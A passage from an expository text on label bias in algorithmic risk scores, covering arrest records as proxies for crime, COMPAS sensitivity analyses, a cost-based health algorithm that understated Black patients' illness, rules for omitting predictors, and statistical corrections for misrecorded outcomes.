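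Other researchers then proved that an imperfect score cannot pass all of these tests if the groups' rearrest rates differ. Suppose police rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, the score gives a high rating to 60% of the people police later rearrest, and 60% of its high ratings are correct. In the first group, 300 high ratings are correct and 200 are wrong, so the false positive rate among the 500 people not rearrested is 40%. In the second, 180 are correct and 120 are wrong, so the rate among the 700 people not rearrested is 17%.

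This dispute set off a great deal of research on fairness. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) object in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* that much of this research treats the recorded outcome as the truth. All of the tests compare the score with rearrest, so they miss errors in the record, as the ranking test did for the two groups of 1,000 parolees. Suppose police rearrest 30% of the people with a certain score in each of two groups, so that the score is perfectly calibrated against rearrest. If police catch 75% of the reoffenders in the first group but only 50% in the second, then 40% of the people with that score in the first group reoffended, compared with 60% in the second.

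### Comparing arrests with other reports of crime

Arrest records for drug offences can be tested for bias by comparing them with surveys of drug use, which are made by people who had no part in the arrests. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019), a law article on racial disparity in prediction, notes that black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but that police have arrested black people for it much more often. If both groups answer the surveys equally honestly, marijuana arrests are a biased label for marijuana use.

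Many criminologists think arrest records are less biased for violent crime than for other crimes, because police have less choice about whether to make an arrest. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that arrests for violence are an almost racially unbiased measure of offending. A main reason for this view is that the racial mix of violent offenders, as victims describe them in surveys, roughly matches that of the people police arrest.

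Fogliato and colleagues tested the idea on individual crimes. They used the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which American police forces send the FBI details of the crimes they know about. An incident file can give the offender's race even if police arrested no one, for example from a victim's description. A researcher can therefore calculate the share of known offences that led to an arrest, separately for black and white offenders.

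The researchers took the files for 2007 to 2016 from 16 states. They kept only incidents with one victim and one offender, each listed as black or white, which left about 3.5 million.

| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested (%) | Black offenders arrested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73 | 67 |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36 | 19 |
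| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57 | 43 |

Police arrested white offenders more often in every category, although the gap is small for murder and rape. This is the opposite of the pattern for drugs. In these states, a score fitted to arrests for robbery or assault would be more likely to understate than overstate offending by black people.

Much of the gap depends on where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. But half of Tennessee's simple assaults by black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those by white offenders, so Memphis's low arrest rate lowered the state's figure for black offenders. Detroit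 had the same effect on Michigan's figure. When Fogliato and colleagues measured the gap within each state and averaged the results, the gap fell to 6 percentage points for both kinds of assault, 11 for robbery and 2 for murder and rape.

They also fitted a regression for each offence, adjusting for factors such as the victim's age and sex, injuries, weapons, the time of day and the size of the police force. White offenders had 3 or 4% higher odds of arrest in assaults and 27% higher odds in robberies, with no statistically significant difference in rapes or murders.

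These estimates depend heavily on which crimes go into the regression, even though they look precise. If a model is correct, its estimate of the effect of race should stay about the same when the mix of crimes changes. When the researchers refitted their model on different subsets of the data, such as incidents with black victims or with older offenders, the estimate varied. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested than black offenders if the victim was white, but this difference shrank or even reversed if the victim was black. These results suggest that no single figure describes the effect of race, although earlier studies had reported one.

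Arrest rates may be lower in places with more black offenders because police put less work into crimes against black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. Forces may also keep records differently, which is a bigger problem for the test. If a force leaves out incidents that don't lead to an arrest, its arrest rate will look far too high. Policing alone seems unlikely to explain why the arrest rate for simple assault was 82% in Vermont and below 35% in Arkansas.

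The second record is only partly independent of the first because the police compile both. It also leaves out crimes the police never heard about. The national victim survey estimates that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. Victims sometimes misdescribe the offender, police sometimes arrest the wrong person, and the files count most Hispanic people as white.

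With those reservations, the results support part of Beck and Blumstein's view, since they show no sign that police arrest black people too readily for violent crimes as a whole. But, as with Ohlin's warrants, records that are roughly right overall can still rank individuals wrongly. Suppose one person in Memphis and another in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about. The first has about a 10% chance of being arrested for it and the second about 22%, so the second will look about twice as dangerous. The type of crime matters too. Averaged across the states, 63% of aggravated assaults led to an arrest but only 29% of rapes, so a score fitted to violent rearrests will tend to underrate the risk from people whose next crime would be a rape.

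### How much bias would change the conclusion

Often no second record exists, or it is too poor to show whether the label is biased. An analyst can then calculate how biased the label would have to be to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS and for a score built on Pennsylvania sentencing data.

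Their method adds one unknown, α, the share of all white defendants who reoffended without a recorded arrest. They call these people hidden recidivists. To simplify the algebra, they assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that the record is correct for black defendants. They admit that neither assumption is realistic. The second matters less than it seems, because α can also stand for the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with black defendants.

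For white defendants, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 23%. Its *false negative rate*, the share of rearrested defendants whom it had rated low-risk, was 48%. To see how α affects these rates, suppose police rearrest 400 of 1,000 white defendants.

| | Rated low | Rated high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 462 | 138 | 600 |
| New arrest | 192 | 208 | 400 |

Now let α be 0.12, so that 120 of the 600 people in the top row did reoffend. They belong in the bottom row, but nobody knows which column they come from. If COMPAS rated all of them low, the true false positive rate is 138 out of 480, or 29%, and the true false negative rate is 312 out of 520, or 60%. If it rated all of them high, the rates are 4% and 37%. The true rates must lie between these extremes.

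The same steps give the general formulas. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of defendants in the top row with low and high ratings, and *C* and *D* the corresponding shares in the bottom row. The true false positive rate lies between (*B* − α)/(*A* + *B* − α) and *B*/(*A* + *B* − α). The true false negative rate lies between *C*/(*C* + *D* + α) and (*C* + α)/(*C* + *D* + α).

Fogliato and colleagues assumed that 12% of white defendants reoffended without being recorded, a figure they chose to make the white defendants' true reoffending rate equal to the black defendants' recorded one. This tests a common defence of COMPAS, that its error rates differ between the groups only because their reoffending rates do. If that were so, the gaps in error rates should disappear once reoffending is equal. Instead, they widen for most ways of dividing the unrecorded reoffenders between high and low ratings.

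COMPAS had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate for white defendants than for black defendants. Counting the hidden recidivists correctly would narrow both gaps only if it raised the white false positive rate and lowered the white false negative rate. The false positive rate rises only if COMPAS gave high ratings to fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists, and the false negative rate falls only if it gave high ratings to more than 52% of them, so the correction cannot narrow both gaps. If COMPAS rated hidden recidivists high as often as recorded ones (52%), the white false negative rate in the example would stay at 48%, but the white false positive rate would fall from 23% to about 16%, further below the rate for black defendants.

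The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is also fragile. In one standard test, an α of 0.04 could overturn it, depending on which defendants were the hidden recidivists, and an α of 0.07 might overturn it whoever they were. Another test compares the two races at each of the ten score levels. There, 20 hidden recidivists were enough in the worst case, with all 20 placed at level 8, where the races already differed most. When the researchers limited hidden recidivists to a tenth of the reoffenders at each level, the number rose only to 30.

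COMPAS's accuracy also becomes very uncertain. When measured against rearrest, it scores about 69% on the ranking test for both races. With an α of 0.05, the true figure for white defendants could lie between 63% and 76%. With an α of 0.12, it could lie between 51%, barely better than chance, and 84%.

Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had found that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The researchers did not have that tool, so they fitted their own score to the commission's data. Their score showed the same pattern, with police rearresting white offenders less often than black offenders who had the same score. The record showed that 13,552 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended. If another 1,001 had reoffended without being recorded, and their scores were distributed in the right way, the difference would disappear. Those 1,001 would make up 6.9% of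 all white reoffenders, recorded and unrecorded. If there were many more, the score could underestimate white offenders' risk.

This matters because the natural correction would lower white offenders' scores and so widen the gap between the races. If white offenders had merely escaped arrest a little more often, the correction would introduce bias into an unbiased score.

A sensitivity analysis cannot establish the value of α, or even which group has the extra hidden recidivists. Fogliato and colleagues thought it reasonable to look for them among white defendants because most recorded arrests are for minor offences, where unequal policing is most likely. For robbery and assault, the incident files from the 16 states give reason to repeat the analysis assuming that the record undercounts black offenders.

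### Estimating the offences nobody recorded

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the missing offences and add them to the record. Mayson, who worked as a public defender in New Orleans, gives an example of why this might matter. Police there arrested black men so often for trivial things that three past arrests suggested only that a black man had been living in the city. A white man with three arrests was much more unusual, and probably more of a risk. A score based on the number of arrests would be the same for both men.

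In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023), Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues tried to measure this effect in four risk instruments now in use. They drew a random sample of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, court records covering 1992 to 2012, and calculated each person's scores from the instruments' published rules.

They first compared black and white people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The black people's scores were slightly higher, by between 0.5 and 2.8% of the instrument's range. The researchers then simulated the crimes for which police had not arrested these people and matched them again, this time on age, sex and the total of recorded and simulated crimes. Now the gap was between 4.5 and 10.7%. (The paper's summary rounds the upper figure to 11.0.)

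| Instrument | Gap with similar arrests (% of range) | Gap with similar arrests and simulated crimes (% of range) |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Both columns use the same scores and differ only in who is compared. Suppose a black man and a white man have each committed ten offences, and police make an arrest for two of the first man's and one of the second's. An instrument that counts arrests will usually give the first man a higher score. The first comparison leaves out this pair because their arrest records differ, but the second includes it because they committed the same number of offences. On the Virginia scale, which ran from 0 to 5 in this sample, the larger gap is about half a point.

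To simulate the missing crimes, Zilka and colleagues divided the number of arrests in each group by that group's arrest rate for the type of offence. If police make an arrest for 5% of offences, 100 arrests imply 2,000 offences, 1,900 of them unrecorded. The arrest rates came from two national surveys. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a health survey in which people say whether they have committed these offences and whether police have arrested them. For violence, theft and other property crime, they used a victim survey, in which victims describe the offender and say whether police made an arrest.

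This procedure depends on many assumptions, including that people report their own offences truthfully, that victims describe offenders correctly, and that national arrest rates hold in one Texas county. The surveys leave out people in prison and many of the very poor. People whom police had never arrested must have committed some of the estimated crimes, so the researchers also had to decide how many to assign to people with arrest records. In the main results, they assigned all the crimes to people with records. They had no survey data showing which of these people had committed the crimes, so they assigned them at random, giving more to people with more arrests for the same offence.

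The gap between black and white people depended little on these last two choices. It remained when the researchers assigned only 30% of the crimes to people with records, and when they gave past arrests up to ten times as much weight. For Hispanic people, adding the simulated crimes barely changed the gap, and the results varied considerably with the assumptions. Zilka and colleagues had little confidence in these results because the victim survey had too few cases to give separate arrest rates for Hispanic offenders.

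The arrest rates matter most. The researchers tried doubling, tripling and quintupling the rates for black people, which widened the gap, but they did not try lowering them. Lowering them would have been more informative, given how different arrests for violence were in the 16 states. The researchers suggest that drug and driving offences are a likely reason the general arrest score has a wider gap than the violent arrest score, which fits the other evidence on drugs.

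Two people who have committed the same number of crimes may not be equally likely to commit another, so the wider gap does not by itself prove that the instruments overestimate black people's risk. But if the survey estimates are roughly right, the gap does show that matching people on arrests can hide most of a disparity.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a review for the *Annual Review of Criminology*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) examined the extensive research on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime. They found few attempts to estimate how much bias those differences add to risk scores.

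Critics of fairness rules argue that equalising error rates between races makes predictions less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that this loss of accuracy is measured against rearrest records, which are themselves biased. They reanalysed the COMPAS data with causal methods and concluded that models like COMPAS worsen the racial bias in the records, and that fairness rules can correct some of it.

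They are right that a score can become worse at predicting arrests while becoming better at predicting crimes. But they also say that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, and without such data it is hard to show that a particular adjustment has made a score better at predicting crimes.

### Faulty records or unequal conditions

Mayson doubts that better records would remove most of the racial gap in scores. She argues that if an event happened more often in one group in the past, an accurate forecast will predict it more often for that group in the future. A gap can therefore arise because the records distort what people did, or because they correctly show that people in different circumstances did different things.

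Mayson calculates that in 2017 police arrested black Americans for robbery at about seven times the rate for white Americans, relative to population. If both groups committed robbery equally often, police would have to be seven times as likely to arrest a black robber as a white one. In the files from the 16 states, they were about half as likely. Those files cover only some states and only robberies that police knew about, but only a very large error could account for the difference between half as likely and seven times as likely. Unequal arrests are therefore unlikely to explain most of the racial difference in arrest rates for robbery, though they could explain most of it for marijuana.

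Mayson insists that a difference in crime rates is not a difference in people's innate tendency to commit crime. Where poverty drives crime and segregation has left black neighbourhoods poorer, crime rates will differ by race for that reason. Opportunity also affects crime rates. White men commit most large financial crimes because they hold most of the jobs that make such crimes possible.

The two sources call for different responses. If the records are distorted, she would have developers choose a better outcome to predict, and abandon the forecast if they cannot find one. If the difference is real, changing the score only hides it. Most crime takes place within racial groups, so a score that misses more crimes by black people will leave more black victims unprotected. When the difference is real, she would keep the forecast but have officials offer help to high-risk people where they can,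 instead of locking them up.

She is also wary of adjusting records to match a guess about true offending. She argues that unless someone knows the real rates, the adjusted score reflects neither the data nor any demonstrable reality. This is a fair objection to treating simulated crimes as facts. But using the arrest records unadjusted also means guessing that police catch the same share of offenders in every group, and that guess looks wrong for drug offences.

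Most of the instruments Mayson discusses predict arrest for any offence, so they count a marijuana arrest and a robbery arrest as the same event. A racial gap in the scores can therefore come partly from police habits and partly from real differences in crime, and no one can tell from the scores how much each contributes.

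## Choosing the outcome and the predictors

Before fitting a score, a statistician decides which recorded outcome to predict and which facts to predict it from. Both decisions affect how much label bias ends up in the score.

### Narrower outcomes and separate outcomes

The simplest change is to predict an event that officials have less choice about recording. A developer can predict arrest for violence instead of arrest for any offence. This leaves out marijuana arrests, which depend heavily on where police look. In the Texas simulation by Zilka and colleagues, the Public Safety Assessment's violent arrest score had a narrower racial gap than its general one. For parole, the same change means predicting new crimes and leaving out violations of parole rules.

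Counting only new crimes as failures leaves fewer failures to learn from. Ohlin had 1,392 violators among his 4,941 paroles, but only 578 had committed new crimes. He would have needed about 11,900 paroles to collect 1,392 men who had. This matters most in small score groups. Of the 191 men who scored −3 or −4, 55.5% violated parole in some way, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. For new crimes the rate was 22%, with a margin of about 6 points. That margin is more than a quarter of the new-crime rate, compared with an eighth for all violations.

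A narrow outcome can also be biased. Arrest rates for robbery differed by race in the files from 16 states, so a score for violent arrests would still be based on uneven records. Counting only convictions makes the outcome depend on prosecutors instead of the parole agent, but prosecutors' habits also differ from county to county.

Another option is to report several outcomes side by side, as Burgess and Ohlin did with minor and major violations. If the two were combined, nobody could tell that most failures in Ohlin's worst group were for broken rules. If a group looks dangerous only on the outcome that officials control most, that is a reason to suspect the record, though not proof of bias. However, somebody has to decide which outcome should count, and with many outcomes, one will probably show a difference by chance. Agreement between outcomes is also weak evidence when the same officers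 recorded both.

### When spending stood in for illness

A third option is to predict something closer to the purpose of the decision. A study of American health care shows the effect most clearly. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they score about 200 million people a year.

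In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used score for patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

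The developer had used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year, leaving race out of the predictors. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 respectively for the median score. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

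The two results fit together because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, too little time because of work or childcare, lower trust in doctors, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Whichever reasons apply, a score that predicted spending accurately would understate how ill Black patients were.

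The costs were recorded correctly, but they measured something other than what the forecaster cared about. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, call this a construct gap. They distinguish it from measurement bias, where the label is the right quantity but the instrument works less well for some groups. Pulse oximeters, for example, missed dangerously low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. They also describe human labelling bias, where the people who assign the labels judge some groups more harshly. The natural remedy for a construct gap is a new label, whereas a faulty instrument needs fixing and biased labellers need better instructions or replacement. A parole warrant could have both a construct gap and human labelling bias, since it covered things other than crime and depended on an agent's opinion.

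### The effect of a different label

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. None used race. Among the 3% of patients each model scored highest, 14.1% were Black for the model predicting total costs and 26.7% for the model predicting chronic conditions.

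The researchers also simulated filling the programme's actual number of places, enough for 1.3% of the sample, from the top of each list.

| How patients were chosen | Black patients (%) | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

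Choosing patients by predicted health instead of predicted costs would bring in many more of the sickest but miss some of the most expensive. A hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money might reasonably object. The researchers reply that such programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, and that they raise some other kinds of spending.

The study's most quoted figure comes from a different simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. No new label alone would produce this increase, because the swaps relied on knowing each patient's race and actual health.

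The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, a new label that combined costs with chronic conditions then cut one measure of the bias by more than 80%. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a digest from a health-care foundation, describes this measure as how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

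A count of chronic conditions includes only those that have been diagnosed. Black patients in the sample averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year against 4.9 for white patients, so doctors may have had fewer chances to diagnose their conditions. If so, the true gap in illness was larger than the study found. The blood tests and blood pressure readings help because they don't depend on a doctor's opinion, but patients still have to turn up for them.

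### When to leave a predictor out

Sometimes the statistician has no better label than arrests or costs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is biased, a predictor can improve forecasts of the label while making forecasts of the true outcome worse. It can therefore be a mistake to follow the usual advice and give the model every available fact, on the reasoning that useful facts improve the forecast and useless ones do no harm.

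Their rule is to leave out a predictor if, among cases that are alike on all the other predictors, it correlates positively with the label but negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse.

The paper's supplement gives a short proof. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *L* the label, *X* the predictors already in the model and *Z* the predictor in question. Let the full score, *F*, be the best forecast of *L* from *X* and *Z*, and let the reduced score, *R*, be the best forecast of *L* from *X* alone. E[ ] means the average over all cases.

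1. The average squared error of any score *S* against the true outcome is E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = E[*S*²] − 2E[*SY*] + E[*Y*²].
2. Subtract the reduced score's error from the full score's error. The last term cancels, which leaves (E[*F*²] − E[*R*²]) − 2(E[*FY*] − E[*RY*]).
3. The reduced score is the average of the full score among cases with the same *X*. The two scores therefore have the same overall average, but the full score varies more, so the first bracket cannot be negative. Call it *G*. It is also the amount by which *Z* reduces the error against the label.
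4. The second bracket is the average covariance between the full score and the true outcome among cases with the same *X*. Covariance is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises. Call this average *C*.
5. Adding *Z* therefore changes the error against the true outcome by *G* − 2*C*.

If *C* is negative, the error rises by more than *G*, so the better *Z* predicts the label, the more it increases the error. When the score is a straight-line function of *Z*, *C* is negative exactly when *Z*'s correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs, which gives the rule.

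The rule is cautious because, by the same formula, adding *Z* does harm whenever *C* is less than half of *G*, even if *C* is positive. In the straight-line case, a predictor is therefore worth leaving out if its covariance with the true outcome, given the other predictors, is less than half its covariance with the label.

None of this applies if the label is the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to the predictors. In that case, adding predictors helps, or at worst does no harm, as the usual advice assumes.

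### Behaviour, neighbourhood and arrest

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the rule with an invented population in which police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Past arrests equal 0.4 times the level of policing, plus 0.4 times past criminal behaviour, plus random noise. Future arrests depend on policing and future behaviour in the same way. Past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. In the simplest version, the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour.

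The best forecast of future arrests from past arrests alone is 0.224 times past arrests. The best forecast that also includes the neighbourhood is 0.076 times past arrests plus 0.370 times the level of policing. The table gives the squared errors calculated from the supplement's formulas, along with those from forecasting the average for everyone.

| Forecast | Error against future arrests | Error against future behaviour |
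|---|---|---|
| The average for everyone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Past arrests | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 1.140 |

Adding the neighbourhood makes the forecast of arrests much better, but it makes the forecast of behaviour worse than having no score. In the notation of the proof, *G* is 0.115 and *C* is −0.024, so the error measured against behaviour rises by 0.115 + 0.047, or 0.162.

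Two hypothetical people both have past arrests one standard deviation above average, but policing is one standard deviation above average where the first lives and one below where the second lives. The full score is 0.45 for the first person and −0.29 for the second. But fewer offences lead to the same arrest record where there are more police, so the first person has probably committed fewer. Expected future behaviour is 0.11 for the first person and 0.27 for the second, so the full score ranks them in the wrong order. The reduced score is 0.22 for both, which is still too high for the first person because past arrests already reflect the policing. A better forecast would use the neighbourhood to lower the first person's score, but that requires a model of the bias.

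In a real city, the neighbourhood might well affect behaviour. If that effect is weaker than about 0.09 in this example, the correlations have opposite signs and an analyst following the rule would leave the neighbourhood out. According to the exact formula, leaving it out helps until the effect reaches about 0.38, almost as large as the effect of policing on arrests. An analyst who drops predictors only when the signs are opposite will therefore keep some that do harm.

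### Tests on arrest and health records

For a more realistic test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so they simulated it. In the simulation, a 30-year-old with two past arrests had a 43% chance of reoffending if arrested in an ordinary district. For a heavily policed district, they varied the chance using a single number, ρ, and it was 21% when ρ was −1 and 67% when ρ was 1.

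The model ranked people better without the district whenever ρ was negative, and better with it once ρ was clearly positive. This confirms that the result also holds for a ranking test and a realistic mix of ages and records. It is not evidence for or against including the district in a real score, because the researchers chose ρ themselves.

Their second test used the synthetic hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which included a measure of illness. One model predicted costs from all 150 available predictors. The other predicted costs from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic facts such as race. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more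 Black patients. They dropped the 22 predictors together, so the result doesn't show which ones made the larger model worse.

### Judging a relation nobody has recorded

To apply the rule, an analyst has to know how a predictor relates to the true outcome. The analyst can only calculate how it relates to the label, which is used because the files don't contain the true outcome.

The most direct solution is to find the true outcome for a small sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that a sample too small for training a model may still be large enough for choosing between two. In the worked example, an analyst who knew how about 150 people had really behaved would have roughly an 80% chance of showing that the score without the neighbourhood had the smaller error. Comparing the two scores directly takes far fewer people than proving that the correlation with behaviour was negative, which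 would take about 1,600. Even 150 reliable answers about crime can be expensive to collect, as the Gluecks' interviews with former prisoners show.

If no such sample is possible, the analyst can simulate the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions, as in the arrest test, and check whether the choice of predictors changes. Theory can narrow the range. For example, someone who knows how a police force assigns patrols can say whether a district's arrests mostly reflect how much crime occurs there or how many officers patrol it. The researchers advise particular caution with predictors that have no obvious direct connection to the risk, because these often do little to improve predictions of the true outcome.

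A second proxy can also help if its errors differ from those of the first. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) tries this on the synthetic hospital data, treating costs as the biased label and chronic conditions as the unbiased one. When a model predicted costs without race, white patients around the 55th percentile had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, but Black patients had more chronic conditions. An analyst who looked only at costs might conclude that the score was unfair to white patients and add race to correct it. Adding race made costs equal at that percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions. This is what the rule predicts, because at equal scores Black patients had lower costs but worse health.

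The conclusion is only as reliable as the second proxy. If doctors diagnose equally ill Black and white patients at the same rate, a gap in diagnosed conditions at equal scores must reflect a gap in real illness. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that the groups are equally ill, because noisy records can hide a difference. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to detect a biased label without at least one unbiased proxy, and deciding that a proxy is unbiased requires knowledge from outside the data. In criminal justice, convictions are a poor check for bias in arrest records because nearly every conviction starts with an arrest.

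### Collecting more of the same records

Developers often respond to an unfair score by collecting more data, especially on the group it serves worst. This is sensible if the score is inaccurate because the data include too few cases from that group, but it can make the disparity worse if the label is biased.

Li and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which cases to label next to learn the most from a limited budget. They compared five ways of choosing, three of them designed to reduce unfairness between groups. Their first dataset came from the 1994 American census, and the label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. The researchers assumed that the developer really wanted to measure something like skill, and that it was equally common in both sexes. To simulate it, they changed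 the labels of randomly chosen low-earning women until the two rates matched.

Each run started with five men and five women and added one person at a time, up to 200, using the recorded incomes as labels. With one of the methods designed for fairness, the model seemed more accurate for women than for men, and the gap shrank as the data grew. Measured against the simulated true label, the model was less accurate for women and the gap widened, so the method was correcting a disadvantage to men that did not exist.

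Part of this result follows from how the researchers made the true label. Because they picked the women at random, no predictor could identify them. A model that predicted recorded income perfectly would be right about every man and wrong about roughly 23 in every 100 women, so the gap will tend to grow as the model gets better at predicting recorded income.

Their second experiment used real judgments of 1,471 tweets, each of which about ten paid workers had marked as offensive or not. Earlier research had found that labellers too often mark tweets in African American English as offensive. As a deliberate worst case, Li and colleagues took each tweet's label from the available worker with the greatest bias of this kind. They compared the results with majority votes from an earlier project that had told its workers to consider the context. As they added labels in batches of ten, the accuracy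 gap between tweets in African American English and other tweets seemed to close when measured against the biased labels, but it widened when measured against the majority votes.

The biased labels also led to the wrong choice of method. In both experiments, the method that picks the case the model is least sure about looked the fairest of the five under the biased labels but was the least fair under the better ones. These findings concern the gap between groups, not overall accuracy, and the majority votes may contain some bias too. A developer with money for more labels could use some of it to have careful people relabel a sample of the existing cases, which would help show which group the score actually works worse for.

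## Correcting biased outcomes statistically

When nobody can relabel every case, a statistician can try to work back from the recorded outcomes to the true ones. The simplest correction applies to a single rate. The recorded rate is *r* = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of non-failures that officials wrongly record as failures. Solving for *p* gives

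*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Medical researchers use the same formula for diagnostic tests, and call *d* the sensitivity and 1 − *f* the specificity.

In Ohlin's Illinois table, 28% of the men had a violation on record. Suppose agents caught 60% of the men who broke parole and wrongly sent back 5% of the others. The true rate would then be (0.28 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 42%. If they caught 90% and wrongly sent back 15%, it would be (0.28 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 17%. Both pairs of error rates produce the same recorded rate, so we can't use that rate alone to choose between them.

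The score groups help a little to narrow down the error rates, provided agents made mistakes equally often about everyone. Only three of the 120 men with the best scores had a violation on record. If agents had wrongly sent back 15% of the innocent men in every group, about 18 of these men would have had one. The second pair of error rates is therefore impossible if it applies to all the men alike, but it remains possible if agents seldom made mistakes about men with good scores and often did about men with bad ones.

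The formula has two unknown error rates, so finding them takes two outside facts. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) lists three facts, any two of which are enough. If some kind of case never fails, its recorded failure rate consists entirely of mistakes and equals *f*. If some kind always fails, its recorded rate equals *d*. The third fact is the true overall failure rate, perhaps from a survey. For example, if the best-scoring Illinois men never broke parole, *f* is 2.5%. If a survey had also put the true violation rate at 40%, *d* would have to be 67%.

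### Regression with misrecorded outcomes

A risk score needs a corrected rate for each kind of case. *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) puts the formula inside a regression. An ordinary regression for a yes-or-no outcome multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, *G*, using an S-shaped curve. In the corrected version, the probability of a recorded failure is *f* + (*d* − *f*)*G*. A computer then searches for the values of *d*, *f* and the weights that make the actual records most likely.

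The method estimates the error rates from the shape of the curve. True risk on an S-shaped curve runs from 0 to 1, so if the recorded rate levels off at 5% among the safest people and at 60% among the riskiest, those levels are the estimates of *f* and *d*. The method therefore depends on having chosen the right curve, and on *d* and *f* being the same for everyone. A straight line never levels off, so it can't be used to estimate *d* and *f* this way. The errors shrink every effect by the factor *d* − *f*, and a small effect looks the same as a large one that errors have shrunk.

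Ohlin's table shows that the shape of the curve may reveal little about recording errors. The recorded failure rates climb from 2.5% to 75% without levelling off, and an ordinary S-shaped curve fits them well, so the method would probably find few errors. But the rates would climb in the same way if agents had caught a larger share of the failures among men with worse scores.

Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, tested such corrections by linking survey answers about food stamps, an American welfare benefit, to administrative records from Illinois and Maryland showing who had received them. Many recipients had not reported the benefit. In one of the surveys, misreporting made the estimated effect of income on receiving food stamps 18% too large. Random misreporting would have made it about 21% too small, but the people who misreported differed from the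 rest.

A correction for random errors enlarges the estimated effects, so it would have moved this estimate further from the truth. When the errors were not random, this correction made the bias worse in every case that Meyer and Mittag examined. Corrections that let the errors depend on people's characteristics did well, but only with linked records or an accurate model of who misreports. Knowing the overall share of recipients who fail to report also tended to make the results more reliable. In simulations with 30% of the outcomes wrong, the uncorrected estimates usually still had the right sign, unless the errors were strongly related to the predictors.

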